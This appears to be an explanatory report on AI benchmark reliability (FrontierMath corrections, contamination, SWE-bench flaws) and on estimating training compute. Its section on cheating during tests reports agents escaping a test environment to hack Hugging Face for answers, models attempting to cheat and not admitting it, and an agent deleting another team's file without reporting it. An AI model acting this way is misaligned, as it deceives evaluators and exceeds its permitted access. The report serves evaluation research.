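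Mathematicians had reviewed every FrontierMath problem before release. When Epoch AI commissioned second reviews of a random sample, about 1 problem in 20 needed correcting. More faults emerged as models improved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two found in January 2026. One was an error in the grader, so Epoch re-graded its saved answers. The other was an error in the problem statement, which made the old answers useless, so Epoch re-ran the corrected problem on every model that had scored over 10% on the tier. GPT-5.2 Pro gained credit for both problems, which together raised its score by about 4 percentage points.

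A much larger correction began on 11 May 2026, when Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check the flags. *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, by the commentator abvx, lists lost signs, off-by-one errors and correct solutions copied wrongly into the checking code. GPT-5.5 reportedly found many of these errors. The final count was higher than the number first flagged. Epoch released version 2 on 12 June and listed the changes in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

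| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 |

In total, 147 of the 350 problems (42%) were faulty, about eight times the rate that the second reviews had suggested. Epoch doesn't explain the difference. One plausible reason is that a reviewer who reads a solution tends to follow its author's reasoning, including any mistakes, while a strong model works out its own answer, which points to a possible error if it differs from the author's.

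Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board and the ranking of models stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 ranked first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Models tested on both versions scored much higher on the new one. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, reports that GPT-5.5 went from 35.4% to 72.5% on Tier 4 with no change to the model.

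### Rescaling an old score

Many older models will never be tested on the new version, so their old scores need an estimated correction. Epoch AI puts the error rate of version 1 at 43% for Tiers 1–3 and 40% for Tier 4, and rescales scores so that the highest attainable score counts as 100%. If *r* is the raw score and *e* is the share of faulty questions, the corrected score is *r*/(1 − *e*). A raw score of 40% on Tiers 1–3, where at most 57% was attainable, becomes 40/57, or about 70%.

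This assumes that a model earns no credit on faulty questions. If it gets credit on a share *c* of them, the corrected score is (*r* − *ec*)/(1 − *e*), and even small values of *c* matter. The same raw 40% corresponds to 63% on the sound questions if the model gets credit on 10% of the faulty ones, and to 55% if it gets credit on 20%.

Version 2 is a rough test of the rule. The table uses Digital Applied's figures, except for GPT-5.5 Pro's first score, which comes from LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

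| Model, on Tier 4 | Version 1 | Version 1, rescaled | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% | 59% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 39.6% | 66% | 78.0% |
| Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% | 80% | 75.6% |

Rescaling brings all three scores much closer to the new results, but the rescaled scores are still 12 to 14 points too low for OpenAI's models and 4 points too high for Google's system. Chance could explain much of the remaining difference, because the version 2 scores have error margins of about 7 points. The settings may also have differed. Google's first run had no cap on computation, so its drop from first place to second may not mean much.

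The correction can't explain all of GPT-5.5 Pro's rise. Its first score is equivalent to 19 of the 48 private problems, and its second to 32 of the 41 that remained. If it had solved those 19 again and all 12 repaired problems, it would have reached only 31. It must therefore have solved at least one problem that it had missed before and Epoch had not altered.

Some evidence also hints that models sometimes received credit for faulty problems. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists a note from October 2025 in which Greg Burnham found that models had collectively solved 57% of the problems. Epoch later judged the same share of Tiers 1–3 to be sound. If models never received credit for faulty problems, they had already solved nearly every sound one by that date, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence. The note's title says that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of the models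 of the time, and much of the rest now seems to have been faulty.

### Humanity's Last Exam and HLE-Diamond

Rescaling doesn't work when a benchmark's makers change which questions it includes. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) introduced a test of expert-level questions from many academic fields, usually called HLE. An early version had 2,700 questions. According to Scale Labs, part of the company that built HLE with the Center for AI Safety, the makers used models with web search to find questions whose answers were easy to look up. They removed those questions and replaced some from a reserve pool, which left 2,500.

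The two organizations have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, 1,500 fewer than the full exam. *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond in tests by Artificial Analysis (October 2026). That score doesn't show that Opus 5.5 is better than Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 60.9% on the full exam without tools. The two sets can differ in difficulty and subject mix as well as in error rate, and dividing by an attainable maximum can't adjust for the first two. Linking the two versions soundly requires a model tested on both under the same settings.

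### Finding leaked answers

Contamination means that test questions or answers were in a model's training data. A contaminated model may recall an answer without being able to work it out, and its score then overstates how well it would do on new problems. Evaluators have four main ways to look for contamination.

The most direct way to correct for leaked answers is to ask new questions. In the First Proof project, mathematicians contribute problems from their own research whose proofs they haven't published. In June, Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best model got six or seven of the ten problems in the second batch basically right. With ten problems, the standard error of such a score is about 15 percentage points. Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős uses 68 problems that were still unsolved in August 2026, so there were no answers to leak. A low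 score on new questions doesn't prove that other benchmarks are contaminated, though, because the new questions may be harder.

A second method compares a model's scores on questions its developer could have seen with its scores on questions the evaluator kept back. FrontierMath suits this method because OpenAI paid for it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that when the model appeared, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and 28 of the 48 in Tier 4. Epoch held back the rest. Its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* made the same comparison on Tier 4 for the previous model.

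| Model and tier | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |

Contamination would make the first column higher. In Tiers 1–3 it is 10 points higher, but the standard error of that gap is about 7.5 points, so chance could reasonably explain it. The comparison could reliably detect only a leak that raised scores by 15 points or more. In Tier 4 the first column is lower for both models. The method assumes that the two sets are equally hard, but the held-back problems in Tier 4 may have been easier or contained fewer errors. Running another company's model on both sets would help, because that company never had the solutions, so any gap in its model's scores would reflect difficulty alone.

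If an evaluator finds a leak, the score on the held-back questions is the natural replacement. For GPT-5.4 Pro on Tiers 1–3, that would mean reporting 42% with a standard error of nearly 7 points, instead of 50% with a standard error of about 3. This removes a possible bias but makes the estimate much noisier.

The third method is rewording. The evaluator changes the names, numbers or framing of a question, and a model that had memorized the answer should then do worse. In an example from Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem by the topologist Joel Hass, then solved a harder formulation that he suggested. This is good evidence that the model hadn't memorized that particular answer, but it is only one problem.

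The fourth method is to see whether a model can recite the test. OpenAI did this in February 2026 with the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. It gave GPT-5 the full details of each task, including the original programmers' fix, and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns to find out what they remembered. One judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and a second checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away.

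All three models could reproduce the fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Gemini, given only a task's identification number, produced a new validation rule from the fix, with the correct line numbers. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. This shows that the models were trained on some of the material, but not how many points it added to their scores. Training on an answer may also raise a model's score even if the model fails to recite it.

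### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, and then its replacement

Besides the recall experiment, OpenAI based its case against SWE-bench Verified on an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the instructions never mentioned. One test required a function with a specific name, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that the instructions hadn't asked for.

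The 59.4% is a share of the tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because models struggled with them. That share is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. The true figure for the benchmark may be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the 362 tasks outside that group. If those 82 tasks were impossible, the highest attainable score would be about 84%. The record at the time was 80.9%, which would leave only about three percentage points for improvement.

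A model that had seen the answers could still solve some of the faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, equal to 6 points on the benchmark. One task's hidden tests required a parameter that the instructions didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release history. Because of these faults and leaks, a higher score partly reflected greater exposure to the test. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same.

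OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. CAIS also moved its public dashboard to the new test. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, less than five months after making it.

An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. In one OpenAI review, AI agents investigated each of these tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. A separate review, in which five engineers looked at each task, found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates overall that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an earlier audit of the full set that found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable.

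The rescaling rule fails here. If 30% of the tasks were broken and gave no credit, no model could score above 70%. The best model had reached 80.3%, so at least a third of the broken tasks must have given credit. Some have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes, which raises scores. OpenAI's engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, too few tasks to explain the extra 10.3 points. Models must also have used luck, memory or a looked-up solution to pass some tasks whose requirements they had no fair way of knowing.

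The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, summarizes an experiment by the maker of the Composer 2.5 coding model and suggests that looking up existing solutions may account for over half of apparent successes. That estimate is second-hand and higher than the share needed to explain the scores.

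No single coding benchmark has become the standard. Anthropic was still reporting SWE-bench Pro scores in September. Epoch AI now draws on several benchmarks, including DeepSWE, FrontierCode, MirrorCode, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and, still, SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI now favors tasks that experienced developers write specifically for testing, because they avoid the public answers and mismatched instructions that come with real project histories.

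### Cheating during the test

A model can cheat during a test by copying a fix from a project's history, even if its training data did not contain the answers. In a more extreme case in July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the incident.

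Evaluators usually flag suspicious runs by reading the transcript, often after another model has screened it. They look for actions such as editing the tests, reading files that are off limits or searching for the published solution. Asking the model whether it cheated is easier but doesn't work well. In experiments by the UK's AI Security Institute, models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating, and in less than half of cases described it as wrong. Some may have misunderstood the rules.

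In AISI's cybersecurity tests, a model must find a hidden string of text by a permitted route. Across 475 runs per model, the rate of attempted cheating was 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The differences among OpenAI's three models could be due to chance.

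The security company Gray Swan launched a broader comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and didn't report it.

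| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The order of the top models is uncertain. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a rate of 4%, so a single scenario could account for the difference between Astra and Fable 5.2, but not for the gap between those models and the bottom two. These rates aren't a basis for lowering scores on other benchmarks, however. Gemini 3.8 Flash's high score on GPQA Diamond comes from multiple-choice questions, which offer far fewer opportunities to cheat than a computer full of files.

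After an evaluator flags the runs that involved cheating, it still has to decide how to score them. For example, two hypothetical models might each have 100 runs. Model A passes 60 without cheating, passes 2 by cheating and fails 38. Model B passes 50 without cheating, passes 20 by cheating and fails 30.

| Rule for flagged runs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Count as passes | 62% | 70% |
| Count as failures | 60% | 50% |
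| Leave out | 61.2% | 62.5% |

Model B wins by 8 points if cheats count as passes, loses by 10 if they count as failures and is slightly ahead if they are left out. Counting cheats as passes rewards whichever model is best at finding loopholes. Counting them as failures measures honest success, which is what a customer needs, but it may understate ability, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have done as well on those runs as on the rest, which is probably too generous because models are most likely to cheat on the tasks they find hardest to solve honestly.

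The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the affected tasks again. When that costs too much, the first two rules give a range. Without cheating, Model B would score between 50% and 70% and Model A between 60% and 62%, so the test results don't show which is more capable. Undetected cheating could widen these ranges.

### Keeping the old and new series apart

Epoch AI keeps version 1 of FrontierMath on a separate page, marked "old", and changes the version number even for small repairs. In November 2025, it gave models ten times as many tokens and moved from the 1.0 series to version 1.1.0. Scale Labs likewise keeps the 2,700-question exam on a separate leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)*.

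LLM Reference's Tier 4 ranking mixes scores from versions 1 and 2 of the benchmark. It lists GPT-5.5 Pro in 11th place with its version 1 score of 39.6%, just below the Chinese model Qwen3.8 Max with its version 2 score of 46.3%. On version 2, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 78.0%, more than 30 points above Qwen.

Besides its date and the answers to the eight questions, each entry in a record of scores should therefore state the rule for flagged runs and whether the figure comes from a new run, a re-grading of old answers or a calculation. GPT-5.5 would have three entries for Tier 4: 35.4% measured on version 1, 59% calculated from that score, and 72.5% measured on version 2. A chart of progress that has to span both versions should show the break and use rescaled figures only for models that were never tested on version 2, as Epoch does when it includes these scores in its capability index.

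## Estimating a model's training compute from partial disclosures

Outsiders can't repeat a frontier model's training as they can a benchmark run, and most developers no longer say how much computation the training took. Only 1,429 of the 3,731 entries (38%) in Epoch AI's database of AI models have a figure for training compute. Coverage is better for prominent models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts 70 notable new base models from 2023, of which 44 had a figure. Many of these figures are estimates that Epoch's staff made from information revealed by the developer, its suppliers or journalists.

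Training compute totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. The European Union's main legal threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Errors are usually expressed as factors, and an outside estimate is good if it is within a factor of two of the true value.

### Counting the operations

The best method needs two facts about a language model, its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and the number of tokens it processed in training:

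compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is approximately the number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token by multiplying each parameter by a number and adding the product to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. The backward pass then works out how to adjust the model to improve the prediction. For each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs, which is used in the calculation for the preceding layer. Each of these two calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about four operations per parameter, bringing the total to six.

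Meta disclosed enough about Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024, to check the formula. Its technical report gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta's own figure is also 3.8 × 10²⁵. The formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones in the same passage, which adds only about 4% for a model this large and passages of about 8,000 tokens.

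Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parameters. The formula then needs the active parameters, meaning those that a single token uses. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

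Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

Repeated data counts every time the model trains on it. The European Commission (2025) gives the example of a model that made 164 passes over 61 billion tokens, for a total of 10 trillion training tokens.

### Counting the chip-hours

The other main method starts from the hardware:

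compute = chips × peak speed × time × utilization

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for how many operations a chip can do per second. Utilization is the share of that speed that training achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts the usual range for large training runs at 30–50%. Developers rarely publish their utilization, so Epoch prefers to count operations when it can.

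With both kinds of disclosure, an outsider can calculate the utilization and check whether it is plausible. DeepSeek reported 2.79 million hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips but the same peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At full speed, those hours would have produced 2.79 million × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² = 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The operation count came to 3.3 × 10²⁴, so utilization was about 33%.

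| Model | Operations counted | Chip-hours | Maximum at full speed | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | 1.72 million (A100) | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 30.8 million (H100) | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.79 million (H800) | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 33% |

All three utilization figures are in the normal range, which is good evidence that the disclosures are consistent. Meta reported that Llama 3.1's utilization was 38–43% while training was running. The lower figure in the table probably reflects interruptions and other work that used chip-hours but didn't add to the compute count. The check also exposes mistakes, such as using all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters, which would give an impossible utilization of 600%.

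DeepSeek's case also shows how the hardware method can go wrong. Chips work faster on less precise numbers, and DeepSeek did much of its training in an 8-bit format, for which the H800's peak speed is about twice as high. An outsider who knew this and assumed 40% of the 8-bit speed would have estimated about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 2.4 times too high. Developers don't always disclose the format. In Epoch's example, a medical language model called MedBERT was trained for a week on one chip, and the missing format details could change the estimate by a factor of four.

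The assumed utilization matters less, but it isn't negligible. The European Commission estimates 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP for a small language model trained for 370,000 H100-hours at 50% utilization. At 30%, the estimate would be 4.0 × 10²³ FLOP.

### Working from cost or cluster size

When a developer reveals neither chip-hours nor tokens, the approximate cost of training, if known, can still give an estimate of compute. Dividing the cost by the price of renting a chip for an hour gives chip-hours, which the hardware formula converts to FLOP. At $2 per H100-hour, a typical price for 2024, and 40% utilization, a dollar buys about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million.

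Epoch AI estimated the training compute of Mistral Large from a known training cost and a cloud provider's prices. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had only comments from Anthropic suggesting a cost of "a few tens of millions of dollars", from which it estimated a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Estimating a model's compute from cost requires the cost of the final training run, which is a small part of a company's research and development spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024. The midpoints of Epoch's ranges for chips, days and prices give a cost of about $390 million, or 8% of that spending, for the final run of GPT-4.5, the largest model OpenAI trained that year. Epoch puts the share for the Chinese developer MiniMax in 2025 at about 12%, excluding its video model. Treating a whole research budget as the cost of one model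 would overstate the model's compute roughly tenfold.

Cluster size has the same weakness, because the developer may not have used all of the cluster's chips for one model. A data center's power supply gives a rough limit on its number of chips. Epoch multiplies an H100's 700 watts by about 2 to allow for servers and cooling, so 100 megawatts can run roughly 73,000 H100s. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do about 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. Assuming that such a site trained a single model gives an upper limit on the model's compute, and the true figure could be far lower.

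Companies often don't disclose the length of the training run either. Epoch AI studied 38 frontier language models released since 2020 and found that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. It also argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, since a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods. About nine months is therefore a reasonable upper limit to assume when a company has revealed its cluster but not its schedule.

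### Imputing compute from benchmark scores

If almost nothing is known about a model's training, Epoch estimates its compute from its benchmark scores, a procedure called imputation. For each available benchmark, Epoch uses models with known compute to fit an S-shaped curve showing how scores rise with compute. It then finds the compute at which each curve reaches the score of the model being estimated, and takes the median of these values.

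The curve is least useful near the top. If each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 7.4, a score of 55% instead of 50% raises the compute estimate by a factor of 1.26, while a score of 95% instead of 90% raises it by a factor of 2.4. Release-day scores can easily be off by five points, so a score on a saturated benchmark is very weak evidence of training compute.

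Epoch tested the method by leaving out models whose compute it knew and estimating their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Llama 3's largest model was about a third too low, at 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the estimate for the older DeepSeek-V2 was too high by a factor of 4.6.

The main difficulty is that developers keep finding ways to get the same scores from less compute, so a curve fitted to older models overstates the compute of newer ones. Epoch therefore fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, and it declined to impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro because the model was too recent. It also excludes reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which gain much of their score from the computation they use to work through a problem at length before answering. Nearly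 every frontier model now works this way, so imputation is mostly useful for models from 2023 to early 2025.

A compute figure imputed from benchmark scores can't serve as evidence on whether compute predicts those scores, because the estimate already assumes that relationship. If a researcher adds 20 imputed models to a chart of 20 measured ones, the relationship will look tighter, but the chart will contain no new information about compute. Epoch warns against this and labels each entry with its estimation method so that researchers can filter out imputed figures.

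The filter may miss some entries where benchmark scores influenced the compute figure. Epoch's figures for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Mistral Large 2 combine hardware evidence with imputation. Its entry for Inflection-2.5 starts from the developer's statement that the model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which gives 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch raised this to 1.0 × 10²⁵, the reported figure for the previous model, Inflection-2, partly because the new model scored better. A test of the link between compute and scores should exclude such entries, which can be identified by reading the notes on each one.

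### How uncertainties combine

An estimate of training compute is the product of several uncertain quantities. If the number of chips could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction and the length of the run by a factor of 3, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 6, but only if both errors are at their limits and in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they will often partly cancel.

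Errors that multiply become errors that add when one takes logarithms, and independent errors that add combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

combined factor = exp(√((ln 2)² + (ln 3)²)) = exp(√(0.48 + 1.21)) = exp(1.30) ≈ 3.7

This assumes that the errors roughly follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale and that both ranges have the same confidence level. The combined range, a factor of 3.7, then has that level too. Removing the factor of 2 would only reduce the total from 3.7 to 3, so anyone making an estimate should focus on the least certain input.

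GPT-4.5 is a good example because Epoch has published 10th-to-90th-percentile ranges for its cluster and the length of its training run. The table adds the usual range for utilization, also treated as the 10th to 90th percentile. The middle value is the geometric mean of the two ends, so it is above the low end by the same factor as it is below the high end.

| Input | Low | High | Middle | Factor either way |
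|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 | 63,000 | 1.58 |
| Days | 90 | 165 | 122 | 1.35 |
| Utilization | 30% | 50% | 39% | 1.29 |

With the H100's 16-bit speed, the middle values give 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The three factors combine to 1.8, which gives an 80% range of 1.4 × 10²⁶ to 4.7 × 10²⁶. Multiplying all the low values together, and all the high values, would give 0.9 × 10²⁶ to 7.0 × 10²⁶, which is much too wide for an 80% range.

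The assumption that errors are independent often fails. If the chip count and the schedule both come from one inaccurate leaked document, both may be wrong in the same direction, and the full factor of 6 in the earlier example becomes realistic. Errors can also cancel. When a training budget is public, a larger cluster implies a shorter run, so an estimator may know the total chip-hours quite well without knowing the chip count or the length of the run.

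### Epoch's confidence grades

Epoch gives most entries in its database a confidence grade, defined as a 90% interval around the recorded value. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. A single grade covers compute, parameters and training data size, and reflects whichever is least certain, usually compute. An estimate based on known chip-hours and an assumed utilization still counts as Confident, because the assumed range for utilization, 30–50%, is narrow compared with a factor of 3.

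Epoch's list of the largest models, compiled around mid-2025, uses different labels, from "High-precision" through "Low-precision" to "Speculative". The table's grades come from that list, except the one for Grok 4.

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Grade | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Secondhand reports of hardware and duration |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | High-precision | Disclosed parameters and tokens |
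| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Hardware details and benchmark scores |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | Comparison with other models |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | High-precision | Training time, hardware and xAI's statements |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | None given | Grok 3's figure, scaled up |

The grades are coarse, and Epoch's notes on a model are a better guide where they exist. Epoch's guide to estimation uses GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative entry, while the list grades it Low-precision. Taken literally, a factor of 31 around 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP gives a range of 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ and a chance of more than one in three that GPT-4 used less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Hardly anyone who follows the subject thinks it that likely. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch's notes give a probable range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, which is far narrower than its grade implies.

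Grok 4's estimated training compute of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is worth checking because other estimates depend on it. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours at a cost of $490 million, but cautions that the public statements behind these numbers are often vague. At full 16-bit speed, those hours would produce 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the 5 × 10²⁶ estimate implies 57% utilization, which is above the usual range. At 40% utilization, the total would be 3.5 × 10²⁶. Perhaps xAI did some of the work in a faster 8-bit format, or the estimate of either the hours or the total compute is somewhat off. The two totals differ by a factor of only 1.4, but that is a reason to give little weight to Grok 4's small lead over Grok 3.

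Epoch AI still describes Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run in a summary that links to polling data from July 2026. Since Grok 4 came out, developers have opened much larger data centers and released much stronger models, so the largest run to date is very probably one whose size no outsider has established.

### Entries that changed

Epoch AI's *Changelog* covers changes to the documentation, such as the June 2024 decision to define grades as 90% intervals, but Epoch doesn't publish a list of revised estimates. To follow a model's figure over time, a reader needs dated copies of the database, like the vintages economists keep for GDP.

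Epoch reportedly estimated in February 2024 that Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Google's strongest model when it was announced in December 2023, was trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch's mid-2025 list has 5.0 × 10²⁵, a reduction of nearly half. Epoch says it reached the later figure by combining imputation with estimates from the hardware, but it gives no reason for the change in its changelog. The hardware estimate is proportional to the length of the training run, which Google never disclosed, so assuming three months instead of six would halve the hardware estimate.

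The estimate for GPT-4.5, by contrast, went up. The mid-2025 list gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, imputed from benchmark scores. Epoch later obtained better evidence about the hardware, including satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona, and based its analysis of OpenAI's spending on the cluster and the schedule instead. Those inputs give the 2.6 × 10²⁶ calculated above, four times the imputed figure. Epoch did not present this as a correction, and its spending analysis contains no new FLOP figure for the model.

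The two estimates are barely compatible. The 90% range is a factor of about 5 for imputation and about 2.2 for the hardware calculation, so by the same rule as before, error alone could make the estimates differ by a factor of up to 6. The hardware figure still deserves more weight, because its range is narrower and cost estimates also support it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates in a footnote that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less to train than Grok 4's $500 million, but uses a rough figure of $200 million in the main text. Either amount would buy well over 10²⁶ FLOP, whereas the imputed amount of compute would have cost only about $90 million.

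If the hardware estimate is right, GPT-4.5 scored lower than its compute would have suggested, and imputing compute from that score produced an underestimate. A chart using the imputed figure would have hidden this discrepancy, which is the kind of case most important to include when testing how compute relates to capability.

Revising one entry can also change another. Inflection-2.5's figure depends on GPT-4's, so if GPT-4 used twice as much compute as Epoch thinks, 40% of the new figure would be 1.7 × 10²⁵, and Inflection-2.5 would move from the edge of the EU's threshold to clearly above it.

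### What counts as training

Until 2024, including post-training made little difference to an estimate of training compute. Developers typically used about 100 times as much compute on pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, as on the post-training that follows. For DeepSeek-V3, post-training took 5,000 of the 2.79 million chip-hours. Reasoning models changed this, because their developers have them attempt huge numbers of problems and reinforce the attempts that succeed. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. It concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI probably spent more on developing it once experiments are included.

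Multiplying parameters by pre-training tokens no longer accounts for all of a model's training compute. Generating an attempt takes only forward passes, which use two operations per active parameter for each token, and training on it takes another six. Developers rarely disclose how many attempts they generated or discarded.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out what counts as training compute for legal purposes. As a general rule, a developer must include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate non-public synthetic data for training, even data the developer discards. Suppose a model writes 100 samples, at 2 units of compute each, and a model of the same size trains on the best 10, at 6 units each. Generation takes 200 units and training takes 60,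 so counting both makes this part of the total 260 units, more than four times the figure for training alone.

The developer may leave out failed experiments, safety testing, reward models (which score a model's attempts during training) and public synthetic data. It may also leave out the compute used to train a larger "parent" model from which the new one learned. A small model that learned much of its ability from a parent trained with a great deal of compute can therefore have a low legal figure. Two people could correctly report different compute for the same model if one followed Epoch's method and the other the Commission's, so a record of the figure needs to include the definition used.

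### What developers disclose and what the law requires

AI companies now disclose less about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, nine of which concern compute. The average score was 40, down from 58 the year before, and training compute was among the subjects on which companies revealed least. Part of that fall comes from the 2025 edition's revised indicators and its addition of secretive companies such as xAI. But some companies also stopped disclosing information they used to share. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute for its model in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025, even though it was still among the three highest scorers.

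The first check in this section relied on Meta's Llama 3.1 report, but Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Meta's transparency score fell by 29 points.

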